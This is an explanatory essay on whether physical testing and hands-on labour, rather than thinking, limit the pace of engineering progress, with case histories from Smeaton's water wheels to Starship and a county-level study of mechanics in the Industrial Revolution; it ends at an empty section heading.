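# Do physical testing and human labour limit technological progress? Evidence from the history of engineering

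## What it means for testing or labour to hold back invention

People develop new technology by thinking (having ideas, calculating, drawing and analysing), building things and testing what they have built. Historians, economists and AI researchers disagree about which of these limits the pace of progress. Some hold that the main limits are physical tests, such as test flights, furnace runs and clinical trials, and the labour of assembling hardware. Others hold that engineers need so many tests and so much labour because they understand too little about what they are making. The question matters for forecasting the effects of AI, because AI speeds up thinking much more than it speeds up physical work.

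### From idea to production: a vacuum cleaner

James Dyson's bagless vacuum cleaner is a useful example because he counted the prototypes. The idea came from industrial cyclones, which clean factory air by spinning it in a cone so that the dust flies to the wall and drops out. Dyson wondered whether a household machine could do the same. Finding out took him five years and 5,127 prototypes, according to his company's history.

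Dyson spent little of that time on formal design. Mahoney (2008), in *Industrial Design*, notes that he knew nothing of computer-aided design or of computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of how air flows. Ara's *More than 5,000 prototypes* describes his routine: he took the machine apart, altered the angle of a cone or the width of a tube, put it back together and tested it by watching where the dust went. He had to think about what to change next, but rebuilding the machine was hands-on labour, meaning the physical work of building, running, repairing and adjusting things, as distinct from designing and analysing them. He averaged nearly three prototypes a day, so the typical test must have been quick, and the work took five years because there were so many prototypes.

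A working prototype still had to be manufactured and sold. Dyson said in SUCCESS's *James Dyson the Ever Tinkering Engineer* that manufacturers "were too afraid" to invest in new technology, and those that made their money selling vacuum bags had an obvious reason to decline. The machine first went on sale in Japan, at $2,000, and the royalties paid for Dyson's own research centre and factory in 1993. Once a factory is running, another kind of improvement begins. Unit cost, or labour per unit, falls as cumulative production rises, which engineers and economists call the learning curve.

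We can't tell from Dyson's 5,127 prototypes how much testing the vacuum cleaner required, or how far testing held it back. Someone with a good theory of dust in small cyclones might have skipped most of the prototypes, and someone with three workshops might have got through them in two years. Neither would have won over the manufacturers.

Testing or labour can hold back invention by being the binding bottleneck, the input whose increase would speed the whole project most, while increases in the others would do little. Rodrik, a development economist, bases a method for advising poor countries on the idea that some constraints bind more than others and that one should look for the most serious. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives the example of an air force that is out of planes, where hiring more pilots does not help much. Finding the bottleneck means working out what would have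 happened with more of one input and the same amount of the others, which a single case history cannot show.

### Too few tests, slow tests and uninformative tests

People who call testing the bottleneck may have any of three problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

Testing may hold back invention because too few tests can be run in a given time. A firm can usually raise this number, called test throughput, by buying more test rigs or laboratory mice.

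Tests may take too long. Test latency is the time between starting a test and having its result. Extra rigs don't reduce it, so when each test depends on the result of the last, the total time depends on latency. Ten three-month tests in sequence take thirty months, however many laboratories are available. Reports of fast robotic laboratories often fail to distinguish latency from throughput, the number of tests completed in a given time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, sixteen at a time, where a chemist would have needed about half a day for each. That is about forty times the chemist's throughput. But if the system ran full batches day and night, each batch took around four and a half hours, so no single result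 arrived much sooner.

Engineers may also learn too little from each test. How much they learn depends partly on test design, the choice of what to test and how. In Fortune's *Billionaire Inventor James Dyson on His Tedious Creative Process* (2016), Dyson gives his rule as "only make one change at a time", because otherwise nobody knows which change made the difference. The rule makes results easy to interpret, but it takes many tests and misses effects that appear only when two parts change together. Since the 1920s, statisticians have had designs that vary several things at once and let them calculate the separate effects afterwards. These designs need more analysis but fewer tests for the same precision.

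The other part is predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking in real use, measured as a correlation. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed testing possible eye drugs on cells taken directly from retinal tissue. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line because it was quicker and easier to get, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If the drugs that do best on the cell line differ from those that do best in patients, more such tests will mostly produce more wrong answers.

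Spescha (2026) arrives at a similar list from the philosophy of science in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*. Good tests are fast, cheap and easy to run in parallel, and their results are true, certain and detailed. Cost and ease of running in parallel determine throughput, speed determines latency, and truth, certainty and detail determine how much a result teaches. Spescha thinks one property can make up for another only to a degree, and uses the list to explain why fields progress at different speeds. Programmers see almost at once whether a change to an algorithm worked. Chemists often wait hours or days, doctors running a randomised trial wait years, and some particle physics experiments take decades from planning to result.

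Engineers can get around some of these limits through learning before doing, which means solving problems in a laboratory, model or simulation before full-scale use. Wind tunnels, pilot plants and computer simulations all serve this purpose. Spescha calls them "vicarious trials" and adds that trials of the physical prototype are still decisive.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave an argument in 1967 about how much a program gains from extra processors, and it applies to any process with several parts. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the share of time that part takes. If a part takes a share p of the total time and somebody makes it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

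1/((1-p)+p/s).

However large s becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/(1-p). *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an everyday example. A shopper spends two hours riding a horse to and from the grocery store and one hour inside it. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, a speedup of 2.5, and 60 of the remaining minutes are spent in the store.

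Now take an engineering project of 100 weeks, with 40 weeks of thinking, 35 of testing and 25 of building, done one after another.

| What changes | Thinking | Testing | Building | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.4 | 35 | 25 | 60.4 | about 1.7 |
| The same, and better thinking halves the testing | 0.4 | 17.5 | 25 | 42.9 | about 2.3 |
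| The same, and it halves the building too | 0.4 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 30.4 | about 3.3 |

Going from thinking 100 times faster to thinking infinitely fast would save less than three days, while halving the tests would save more than four months. Once thinking is fast, its exact speed hardly matters, and the dispute is mostly about whether thought can replace tests and labour. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, the scarcer input holds back output.

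The 40 weeks are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Blekhman, writing about biomedical research, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so speeding them up would barely help. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation, for a speedup of at most about 1.4 times, and maybe 90% of what slows pure mathematics, for a speedup of up to ten times. Both writers' figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

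Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to look back on projects they had led, which had lasted 72 months on average. The researchers attributed 73% of the time to cognitive tasks. Removing all of that time would make the projects nearly four times as fast, but faster thinking could not remove all of it, because "cognitive" here covers everything except running the experiments. It includes publication, which the researchers ranked among the slowest steps. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study that the paper cites, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. For most of that time the manuscript is waiting in a queue, and a faster-thinking author would not shorten the wait.

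The same paper adds to the formula a term for time that nobody can shorten, such as the time cells or tumours take to grow. Its worked example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 of physical work that automation could speed up, and 3 of biological waiting. If cognitive work becomes 100 times faster, the project takes about 12 months. If physical work also becomes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and biological waiting rises from 8% of the total to 83%. Seven of the eight researchers thought the factor of 25 was too high for running experiments.

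Amdahl's law also assumes the project is fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI agents, cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. An engineering firm with far more capacity for thinking might likewise run twenty projects at once, each taking 60 weeks. Its output would rise greatly if it could find enough test rigs and builders for all twenty.

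### The two positions

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued against what he called thinkism, the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem just by thinking about it. He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages from the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Simulation helps only partly, because somebody has to check the simulated cell against a real one, at the real one's speed. Kelly did expect a superhuman AI to accelerate science, but not to produce instant results.

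In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram makes the stronger claim that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them step by step, and that no intelligence can find a shortcut. This limits prediction more than it supports physical testing, since a computer could sometimes run the steps.

Blekhman gives the recent example of Capable, a San Francisco start-up, which announced a laboratory that goes from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules designs drugs. The time savings came from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. This is good evidence that design was not the slow step. It also suggests that biology did not cause a fair part of the usual delay, because the company removed that part by reorganising.

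People who hold the opposing view accept Amdahl's law and agree that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait. They argue that most tests and much labour make up for limited understanding, so better thinkers would need less of both. According to If Anyone Builds It, the answer is often already present in old data, and where it is not, a good thinker can find a quicker test or learn more from each one. Software engineers can test very easily, so they test constantly and fix what breaks. The builders of space probes cannot do that, so they put far more thought into each launch. This contrast shows that people substitute thought for tests when testing is harder, but not how far they can do so, and probe builders still test a great deal on the ground.

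The same question applies to human labour, except that machines might replace it. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a future in which AI directs robots that do all physical work. Even then, there would be a limit to how fast robots could build an object of a given size, though they could build smaller objects faster.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects both positions in their extreme forms and expects the answer to vary by task and time horizon. Animal experiments may be unavoidable this year, but in ten years intelligence might have produced a laboratory method that makes them unnecessary. Few people on either side would deny this outright. They disagree about how much intelligence can reduce testing and labour, and the bolder forecasts require large reductions. Amodei has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. To speed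 up the 100-week project tenfold, testing and building would have to shrink from 60 weeks to under 10.

### Other things that hold projects up

The bottleneck may be capital, regulation, demand or coordination rather than any of the three. Duraisamy lists capital, regulation and safety certification among the things that slow science and engineering, and gives ten-billion-dollar telescopes as an example of the first. A lack of demand stopped Dyson for a while. Coordination is harder to see but may be as important. All eight researchers in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and Blekhman puts the wait for a grant at 12 to 18 months.

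Organisational delays are easy to mistake for slow testing. In a four-year clinical trial, the course of the disease may account for one year, and recruiting patients and getting signatures for the other three. Only the year due to the disease is a limit set by the physical world.

### Why no single measure settles it

Engineering productivity is design progress per unit of engineering effort, such as the engineer-hours or development time needed for a comparable product. It is hard to use to settle the matter because "progress" can mean different things. Lienhard (1979), a mechanical engineer writing on the history of technology, pointed out that a single machine may improve in horsepower, power for its weight or thermal efficiency, and suggested choosing a measure that engineers were actually trying to improve. The choice matters even more across whole fields. Nintil's *No Great Technological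 Stagnation* finds that aircraft speeds stayed flat while other technologies kept improving through years that economic statistics record as stagnant. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) warns that GDP may be a poor guide to when any particular technology arrives. Blekhman thinks counting papers is no better, now that AI makes them easy to write.

There is a large literature on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports considerable agreement that constant research effort does not bring constant percentage gains. By this measure, research productivity would decline even for a machine that improved by the same absolute amount every year with constant effort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) repeats a 2020 estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times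 as many researchers as in the 1970s. Even if the decline is real, the ratio of output to effort doesn't show whether those researchers might be solving harder puzzles, running more tests or maintaining more complicated equipment.

### Why the question presses now

For most of industrial history, firms that hired more engineers also built more test rigs, and it seldom mattered much which of the two was scarcer. AI can now increase the amount of research work done without adding test rigs. Blekhman describes two systems, Robin and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, that did in hours the reading, hypothesis-forming and data interpretation that take a research team weeks or months. *From AGI to ASI* cautions that such automation covers only the cognitive side of research, and that how much experiments also speed up depends on the field.

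Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes picking one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. Any such estimate needs a figure for how far good thinking can replace testing and building, and most of the evidence for that figure comes from past engineering work.

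## Case histories of testing in famous engineering projects

Historians and engineers have recorded a few development projects closely enough to show how many tests they took, how long the tests lasted and what finally solved the problem. Five of the six cases here date from the 1750s to the 1960s, and the sixth, SpaceX's Starship, is still under way. In most of them, engineers got stalled work moving again by changing how they tested, and seldom by running more of the same tests.

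### Smeaton's model water wheels

In 1752 John Smeaton, an English instrument maker and later civil engineer, built a model to measure how much of a stream's power a water wheel can deliver. Millwrights had centuries of experience and mathematicians had a theory, but they had few careful measurements to check either against.

Smeaton's model water wheel was small enough for one person to work. The Science Museum Group's *Smeaton's Apparatus for Determining the Efficiency of Water Wheels* describes a replica that is 1.8 metres long and weighs 84 kilograms. A hand pump kept the water in a cistern at a fixed height. The water turned a wheel about two feet across, which wound up a cord that lifted a pan of weights. Smeaton counted the turns in a minute, multiplied them by the weight, and repeated the run with a different weight. In one set of runs, 4 pounds gave 45 turns and a product of 180,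 8 pounds gave 30 turns and the highest product, 240, and 12 pounds stopped the wheel.

Friction takes a large share of the power in a small machine, so it could have spoiled these measurements. Smeaton wound the cord the other way, so that the weight helped turn the wheel, and adjusted the weight until the wheel turned equally fast with and without the water. The water was then neither pushing the wheel nor holding it back, so the rim must have been moving at the water's speed. This gave him that speed without any theory, and he used a similar method to measure the friction.

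Smeaton, in *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind* (1759), reported 27 sets of runs on undershot wheels, which the stream pushes from below, and 16 on overshot wheels, where water fills buckets at the top. He also reported 19 sets on windmill sails, which he swung through the air on a long arm. If the sets he printed in full are typical, he made roughly 750 runs of about a minute each, or some 13 hours in total. Pumping, adjusting and calculating must have taken far longer, since he spent 1752 and 1753 on most of the experiments.

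The results contradicted the theory on several points. Overshot wheels delivered about two-thirds of the water's power and undershot wheels only about a third, although one might expect the same water falling the same distance to drive both equally well. Smeaton concluded that water loses part of its power when it strikes a board. Among windmill sails, the one set at the angle geometers had long accepted as best performed worst. It scored 318 on his measure, while the best sail of the same area, which was twisted along its length, scored 639.

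A better theorist could have worked out some of Smeaton's results. The accepted theory assumed a wheel in an open river, where water can escape sideways, but Smeaton's wheel ran in a channel, where the water pushed it more than twice as hard as predicted. He later learned that the mathematician Leonhard Euler had noted this doubling in a memoir for 1748, although Euler too had appealed to experience as well as theory.

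Smeaton then held the results back for about six years because he wanted to try his rules on real mills first. Checking the results at full size therefore took longer than getting them. He knew that "a thing may do very well in a model" and fail at full size, which is the problem of predictive validity. He designed 54 watermills and 6 windmills over his career, according to the Mills Archive's *John Smeaton* (2022), which gave him good opportunities to try the rules. His contribution to the subject was an accurate test, which depended on workmanship, including a pump made so carefully that every stroke delivered the same amount of water.

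### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright at first tested their designs by building and flying one glider a year. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* estimates that a workable design could have taken several lifetimes at that pace. Each trial also taught them little about any one part of the glider, because the wind, the pilot and every feature of the glider all affected the result. They had designed the wings using lift tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, but the gliders produced less lift than they expected from the tables.

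The Wright brothers' first quick test used a bicycle. They mounted a wheel on the handlebars, fixed a small wing and a flat plate to it, and rode through Dayton, Ohio, to compare the wind's force on the two. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* explains that the wing again gave less lift than Lilienthal's figures implied, but that the conditions were hard to control. So the brothers built a wind tunnel with two delicate balances that showed the forces on a wing by the angle of a pointer.

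Accounts differ on how many model wings the Wright brothers tested. NASA says they tried between 100 and 200 in quick preliminary tests in October 1901, then chose about 30 for closer study. Others count more than 200. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the formal tests ran from 22 November to mid-December and covered 38 wings, each at 45 angles. That would be about 1,700 settings in three weeks, or more than 70 a day. Another account gives 45 as the number of wing shapes, so one of these figures may be a mistake. Even at the low end of NASA's range, the brothers went from testing one glider a year to testing 100 small wings in about three months.

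They also chose the wings so that they could see how lift depended on each feature. NASA describes three models that were flat plates of equal area and differed only in their ratio of length to width. Three more had the same area and the same square outline and differed only in curvature. According to the Commission, the brothers never tested their next glider's wing in the tunnel, so they presumably worked out its shape from the trends in these results.

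The tests also showed, to the brothers' surprise, that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. Much of the shortfall in lift came from the figure engineers used for air pressure at a given speed, which they had taken from a table in Smeaton's 1759 paper and which was about 50% too high. Other experimenters had published lower values by 1901, so the Wrights might have corrected that error by reading. They could not have found the best wing shape that way, because no theory of the time could predict it.

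### BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst

The chemist Fritz Haber found that nitrogen and hydrogen combine under high pressure, with a catalyst, to form ammonia, the raw material for fertiliser. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. Osmium worked very well, but the world's stock was only a few kilograms. In 1909 the German chemical company BASF assigned Carl Bosch to scale up the process for industrial production, and Alwin Mittasch led the search for a cheaper catalyst.

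Chemists had no theory to predict which catalysts would work, so Mittasch's team worked through nearly the whole periodic table. They designed small high-pressure reactors with a removable cartridge that held about 2 grams of catalyst, which made it easy to change the sample. By 1910 they had tested more than 2,500 formulas in 6,500 runs. Even over two full years, that averages nearly nine runs a day.

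The team had some guidance in its search. A sample of Swedish iron ore did much better than pure iron, and Mittasch suspected that impurities were the reason, so the team tested iron with other substances added. The best catalyst was iron with a little alumina and potassium oxide. Ammonia plants still use catalysts based on it, so the ranking from the tiny reactors evidently held in full-size ones.

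Understanding the ammonia catalyst has taken far longer than finding it, and chemists in 1910 would have waited decades if they had wanted a theory before testing. In 2025, the Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* was still explaining how the catalyst's additives work. They form a cement-like material that holds the catalyst's pores open, and a finely spread form of potassium controls the reaction rate.

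The project's other obstacle was that its first steel reactors burst, as BASF (2013) recounts in its own history. More catalyst tests did not help with this. Bosch, who had experience in metallurgy, studied the metal closely and found that hot hydrogen under pressure had made the steel brittle, so he lined the reactor with soft iron. The factory began production in September 1913, about three years after the team had its basic catalyst recipe, so the catalyst can hardly have been the bottleneck during that time.

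### Propeller tests and parameter variation

Early aeroplane designers needed to know how much thrust a propeller would give at each flying speed, and how much engine power it would absorb. The theories of the 1910s and early 1920s gave only rough answers, so William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested families of model propellers in a wind tunnel. They varied the blade shape, air speed and rotation speed, as *The Durand Lesley propeller collection* (2015) summarises.

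Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, made these tests the subject of a 1979 article on engineering method. The tests used parameter variation, in which the engineer lists the quantities that define a device and its working conditions, then varies each one in steps while holding the others fixed, measuring the performance at each step. A designer can then choose from the resulting tables or charts, even if nobody knows why one shape does better than another. Smeaton had used the same method on his wheels and the Wrights on their wings.

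The number of tests grows quickly. If five quantities define a propeller's shape and each is tested at three values, changing one at a time from a standard propeller takes 11 models. Testing every combination, which also shows the quantities' joint effects, takes 3⁵, or 243.

Theory could not predict a propeller's performance, but it could reduce the number of tests needed. Performance depends mainly on V/(nD), where V is the airspeed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. This ratio is the distance the propeller advances in one turn, measured in diameters. It is 0.7 for a 3-foot model turning 30 times a second in a wind of 63 feet per second, and also for a 9-foot propeller turning 20 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 126 feet per second. Testing a model at every combination of ten airspeeds and ten rotation speeds would take a hundred tests. Because only the ratio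 matters much, a dozen or so are enough to plot performance against it, and the curve applies approximately to the full-size propeller as well.

The approximation needed checking, and in 1926 Durand and Lesley published a comparison of propellers in flight with similar models in the tunnel, which Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* lists among their reports. Designers used their data for years, long before computer simulation took over part of such work, although the two men had no deadlock to break and made no famous discovery.

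The propeller tests substituted for a missing theory, so people who expect intelligence to replace tests can cite them as evidence. But the theory was missing despite the work of capable aerodynamicists in several countries, and designers needed propellers in the meantime.

### Bombs in the F-1 rocket engine

Five F-1 engines, each giving about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took American astronauts to the Moon. Early versions of the engine tended to destroy themselves through combustion instability. A small disturbance in the burning sent a pressure wave round the combustion chamber, the wave made the propellants burn unevenly, and the uneven burning strengthened the wave. In 44 full-size tests between January 1959 and May 1960, the instability started on its own 20 times, with pressure swings larger than the average pressure in the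 chamber.

*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reconstructs the next stage from the test records. In October 1962 engineers began an all-out effort called Project First, and by September 1966 they had run about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. They worked mainly on the injector, a metal plate about a metre across that sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the chamber, and on the baffles, metal walls rising from the plate to break up the waves. They tried 14 injection patterns and 15 baffle layouts. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* counts 210 injector designs in all, or about ten firings for each.

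As the injectors improved, instability became rarer and so harder to study. If an engine goes unstable in one firing out of a hundred, a few dozen clean firings are weak evidence that it is stable. It takes about 300 clean firings in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a hundred.

So the engineers caused the instability themselves. About a second after the engine reached full power, they set off a bomb containing less than a gram of powder in the chamber. The explosion roughly doubled the pressure for an instant, and the engineers measured how many milliseconds the engine took to settle down. This gave them a measurement from every firing, including those in which nothing would otherwise have gone wrong. One injector would have seemed safe in ordinary firings, because it ran for 11,040 seconds (about three hours) without a spontaneous instability, but it did not reliably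 recover from the bomb.

With a number to improve, the engineers could see which changes helped.

| Injector with baffles | Time to recover from the bomb |
|---|---|
| Starting design, 1962 | No recovery |
| Wider fuel holes, which halved the speed of the fuel | 183 milliseconds on average |
| Slower fuel, with its jets meeting further from the plate | 27 milliseconds on average |
| Much faster oxygen jets as well | 14 milliseconds or less in six tests |

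Theory was young, but it helped the engineers choose which changes to make. Experiments at Princeton University had suggested that waves grow most easily when the propellants burn close to the injector, and slower fuel moved the burning further away. The engineers also extrapolated from their own tests. After testing oxygen at 42 and 51 metres per second, they predicted that speeds above 61 metres per second would bring recovery in under 10 milliseconds. They tried 68.5 and came close to that time. The engineers repeatedly tried to do without baffles, which reduced performance somewhat, but the engine never recovered from the bomb without them.

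Project First improved the test and greatly increased the rate of firing. It carried out 2,000 firings in four years, or about ten a week, compared with fewer than three a month in the early programme. Funding and the number of researchers changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the record how much each change contributed. The total is also a poor guide to how many firings the solution required. More than 90% of the firings went to one family of injectors, and the engineers had confirmed the main features of a stable design by the end of June 1964. They used many of the later firings to refine the design and qualify it to carry people.

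According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn Vs between 1967 and 1973 without combustion instability. As at BASF, understanding lagged behind practice. Oefelein and Yang wrote in 1993 that full-scale tests were still the largest and most reliable source of data for designers of such engines.

### Starship

SpaceX tests the complete Starship rocket much more often than the Saturn V's builders tested theirs. Starship is larger than the Saturn V, and SpaceX intends to recover and reuse both stages. Starship first flew in April 2023, and by mid-November 2026 SpaceX had launched 15 test flights, an average of one every three months.

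Starship's test record is mixed but has improved. Cameron and Kovac (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, called the July 2026 flight the second success in a row after "years of botched tests", although the booster exploded when it hit the water. In September the ship reached orbit for the first time, but an engine shut down early during the ascent and SpaceX cut the mission short (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). In November the booster missed its planned return to the launch tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. The ship deployed 26 satellites, and the next day the tower's mechanical arms caught the ship, the first time this had been done (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026).

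The flights take up little of the time. The November flight, much the longest, lasted 22.5 hours and came 46 days after the one before. SpaceX spends the rest of the interval building and checking hardware, working out what went wrong and getting permission to fly. Aviation Week reported that the US aviation regulator had to close its investigation into a mishap on the previous flight before the July flight could go ahead. SpaceX has been shortening the gaps between flights. *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026) gives 16 December as the earliest date for the next launch, which would be 33 days after the last and the shortest interval so far.

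The Saturn V reached orbit on its first flight and carried astronauts on its third. Its builders did much more of their testing on the ground than SpaceX has for Starship, including the F-1 engine firings, and they had no plans to land and reuse the rocket. Starship's record is therefore not evidence that engineers have become more dependent on flight tests. SpaceX chose to fly early and often, and to accept losses that a programme with fewer rockets could not sustain.

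### Small tests and full-size tests

| Project | One test | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Smeaton | A run of a model wheel | About a minute of running each |
| Wright brothers | A small wing in the tunnel | 100 to 200 or more wings in about three months |
| BASF | A run with 2 grams of catalyst | About nine a day |
| F-1 | A firing with a full-size injector | About ten a week |
| Starship | A flight of the whole rocket | One every three months on average |

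Smeaton, the Wrights and Mittasch all made rapid progress by finding a small test that ranked designs in nearly the same order as full-size use. Finding such a test took thought, but it saved a great deal of labour, since a 2-gram cartridge takes far less work to make than a factory reactor. The F-1 engineers also built small test chambers, including one with transparent walls to watch the burning, but these could not reproduce the F-1's combustion exactly. They had to fire full-size hardware, and they made progress by learning more from each firing.

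### What case histories can't show

These projects are a biased sample because they are famous for succeeding. Other inventors have run thousands of tests and found nothing, and few people have counted those failures. Engineers who solve a problem on paper leave no tests to count. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, admits a similar bias in his survey. His examples came from crowd-sourced suggestions, and he and his colleagues favoured advances with a clear measure of progress. He thinks it about as likely as not that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong.

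Korzekwa found that experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody demonstrated it. Few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected the atomic bomb to fail. Tests settled these questions when argument had not. This is good evidence that the experts of the time needed tests, but weaker evidence that a much better thinker would have needed them given the same facts. Korzekwa blames scepticism and misunderstanding for about ten years of the delay to penicillin, during which researchers could have run the decisive tests but mostly did not.

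Engineering projects are rarely done twice, once with many tests and once with few. Among Korzekwa's examples, the atomic bomb comes closest to allowing that comparison, because its materials were so scarce that the designers solved many practical problems before they built and tested a complete device. He thinks that without the scarcity and the hurry, they would have found it easier to build at least one cruder device first. They did replace some tests with thought, but at an expense few other projects could afford, and they still tested components and one complete bomb before using the weapon.

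The choice of cases also affects how important labour appears. It appears less important in famous tests, such as those using wind tunnels or bombs set off in rocket engines, than in the development of James Watt's steam engine. Watt had a good idea but needed a workman who could bore an accurate cylinder.

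## Skilled craftsmen in the Industrial Revolution

The best historical evidence that hands-on skill limited technological progress comes from Britain's Industrial Revolution, the spread of powered machinery that began around 1760. Economic historians have compared whole counties and hundreds of careers, so their conclusions depend less on a few famous projects. Most of their findings concern people who built and improved machines that others had invented.

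### Watt's cylinder

In 1765 James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, worked out how to make a steam engine that burned much less coal. Earlier engines, which Thomas Newcomen introduced around 1712, sprayed cold water into the cylinder to condense the steam, and so wasted fuel reheating the metal at every stroke. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. This made the cylinder harder to seal, because the layer of water that stopped leaks around the piston in Newcomen's engines would have cooled Watt's cylinder. Watt therefore needed a close-fitting piston and a cylinder that was round and straight from end to end.

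At first, James Watt could not find anyone able to make his steam engine. *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011) quotes a letter in which he told his partner John Roebuck that "my principal hindrance in erecting engines is always smith-work". He built an experimental engine in 1768, but its cylinder was flimsy and fitted badly. According to the working-paper version of *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020), he made little headway until he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham in 1774.

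John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who also bored cannon, solved the problem. On older boring machines, the cutter sat at the free end of a bar, so the bar sagged and the cutter followed the bumps in the casting. Wilkinson ran the bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. Boulton wrote in 1776 that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was off by no more than the thickness of an old shilling at any point.

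Workmanship seems to have been the main bottleneck in those years, since more thought about steam would not have made the cylinder rounder. But Watt was also short of money. Roebuck went bankrupt in 1773, and Watt spent much of his time surveying canals for a living. Thought also helped to remove the bottleneck, because Wilkinson got round the shortage of skill by designing a better machine.

Other parts of the engine still depended on skilled craftsmen. Poor castings were the most common cause of trouble in many early Watt engines, and owners plugged leaking boilers with oatmeal and dung until the mid-nineteenth century.

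### Mechanics and textile mills in 41 counties

In the published version of *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) tested whether skill mattered across a whole economy by asking why some English counties industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s while others declined. They expected industry to grow where wages were low and mechanical skill was high. They argue that people in areas with poor soil turned to manufacturing, and in a few places took up demanding metalwork, such as watchmaking and iron founding, which taught skills that machine builders could use.

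No eighteenth-century source gives the number of mechanics in each county, so the researchers used the 1851 census, which lists occupations by age. They counted the mechanics and toolmakers in their sixties by county of birth. These men had turned 14, the usual age for starting an apprenticeship, between about 1795 and 1805, so the count is a rough guide to where boys learned such trades then.

They then ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with textile employment when the other factors stay the same. The results are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the share of men working in textiles associated with a 1% change in the factor. Of the 2020 version's estimates for 1831 below, the first three come from the basic regression and the rest from regressions that add further factors.

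| Factor | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical skill, 1790s | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Farm wages, 1760s | -6.1 | 1.9 |
| Size of nearby markets, 1750 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distance from coal | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Literacy, about 1800 | -1.4 | 2.0 |
| Local banks, 1796 | -0.1 | 0.4 |

Counties with 10% more mechanics had a textile share about 21% larger, and counties with 10% higher wages had a share about 44% smaller. Skill, wages and markets together account for about 70% of the variation in textile share between counties. Gloucestershire dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and by 1851 West Yorkshire's factories had replaced it.

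As a check, Kelly and colleagues ran similar regressions for shoemaking, clothing, food and woodworking, where methods had changed little. Mechanical skill predicted nothing in these trades, as one would expect if it mattered because of the new machines. It also added no predictive power in the metal industries, which grew up near coal, especially in three West Midland counties where people had worked metal for centuries.

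The finding that literacy, banks and coal explain little in textiles is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on only 41 counties. The standard error on literacy is so large that the true effect could be as big as the effect of skill, and the literacy figures come from convicts. The results also depend on the outcome being explained. In a 2023 talk, *The Industrial Revolution and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr presented a regression in which mechanics and water power explained over 85% of the variation in industrial employment as a whole. Skill had an effect in both analyses, but water power had no detectable effect on textiles in the working paper.

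### Which came first, the skill or the industry?

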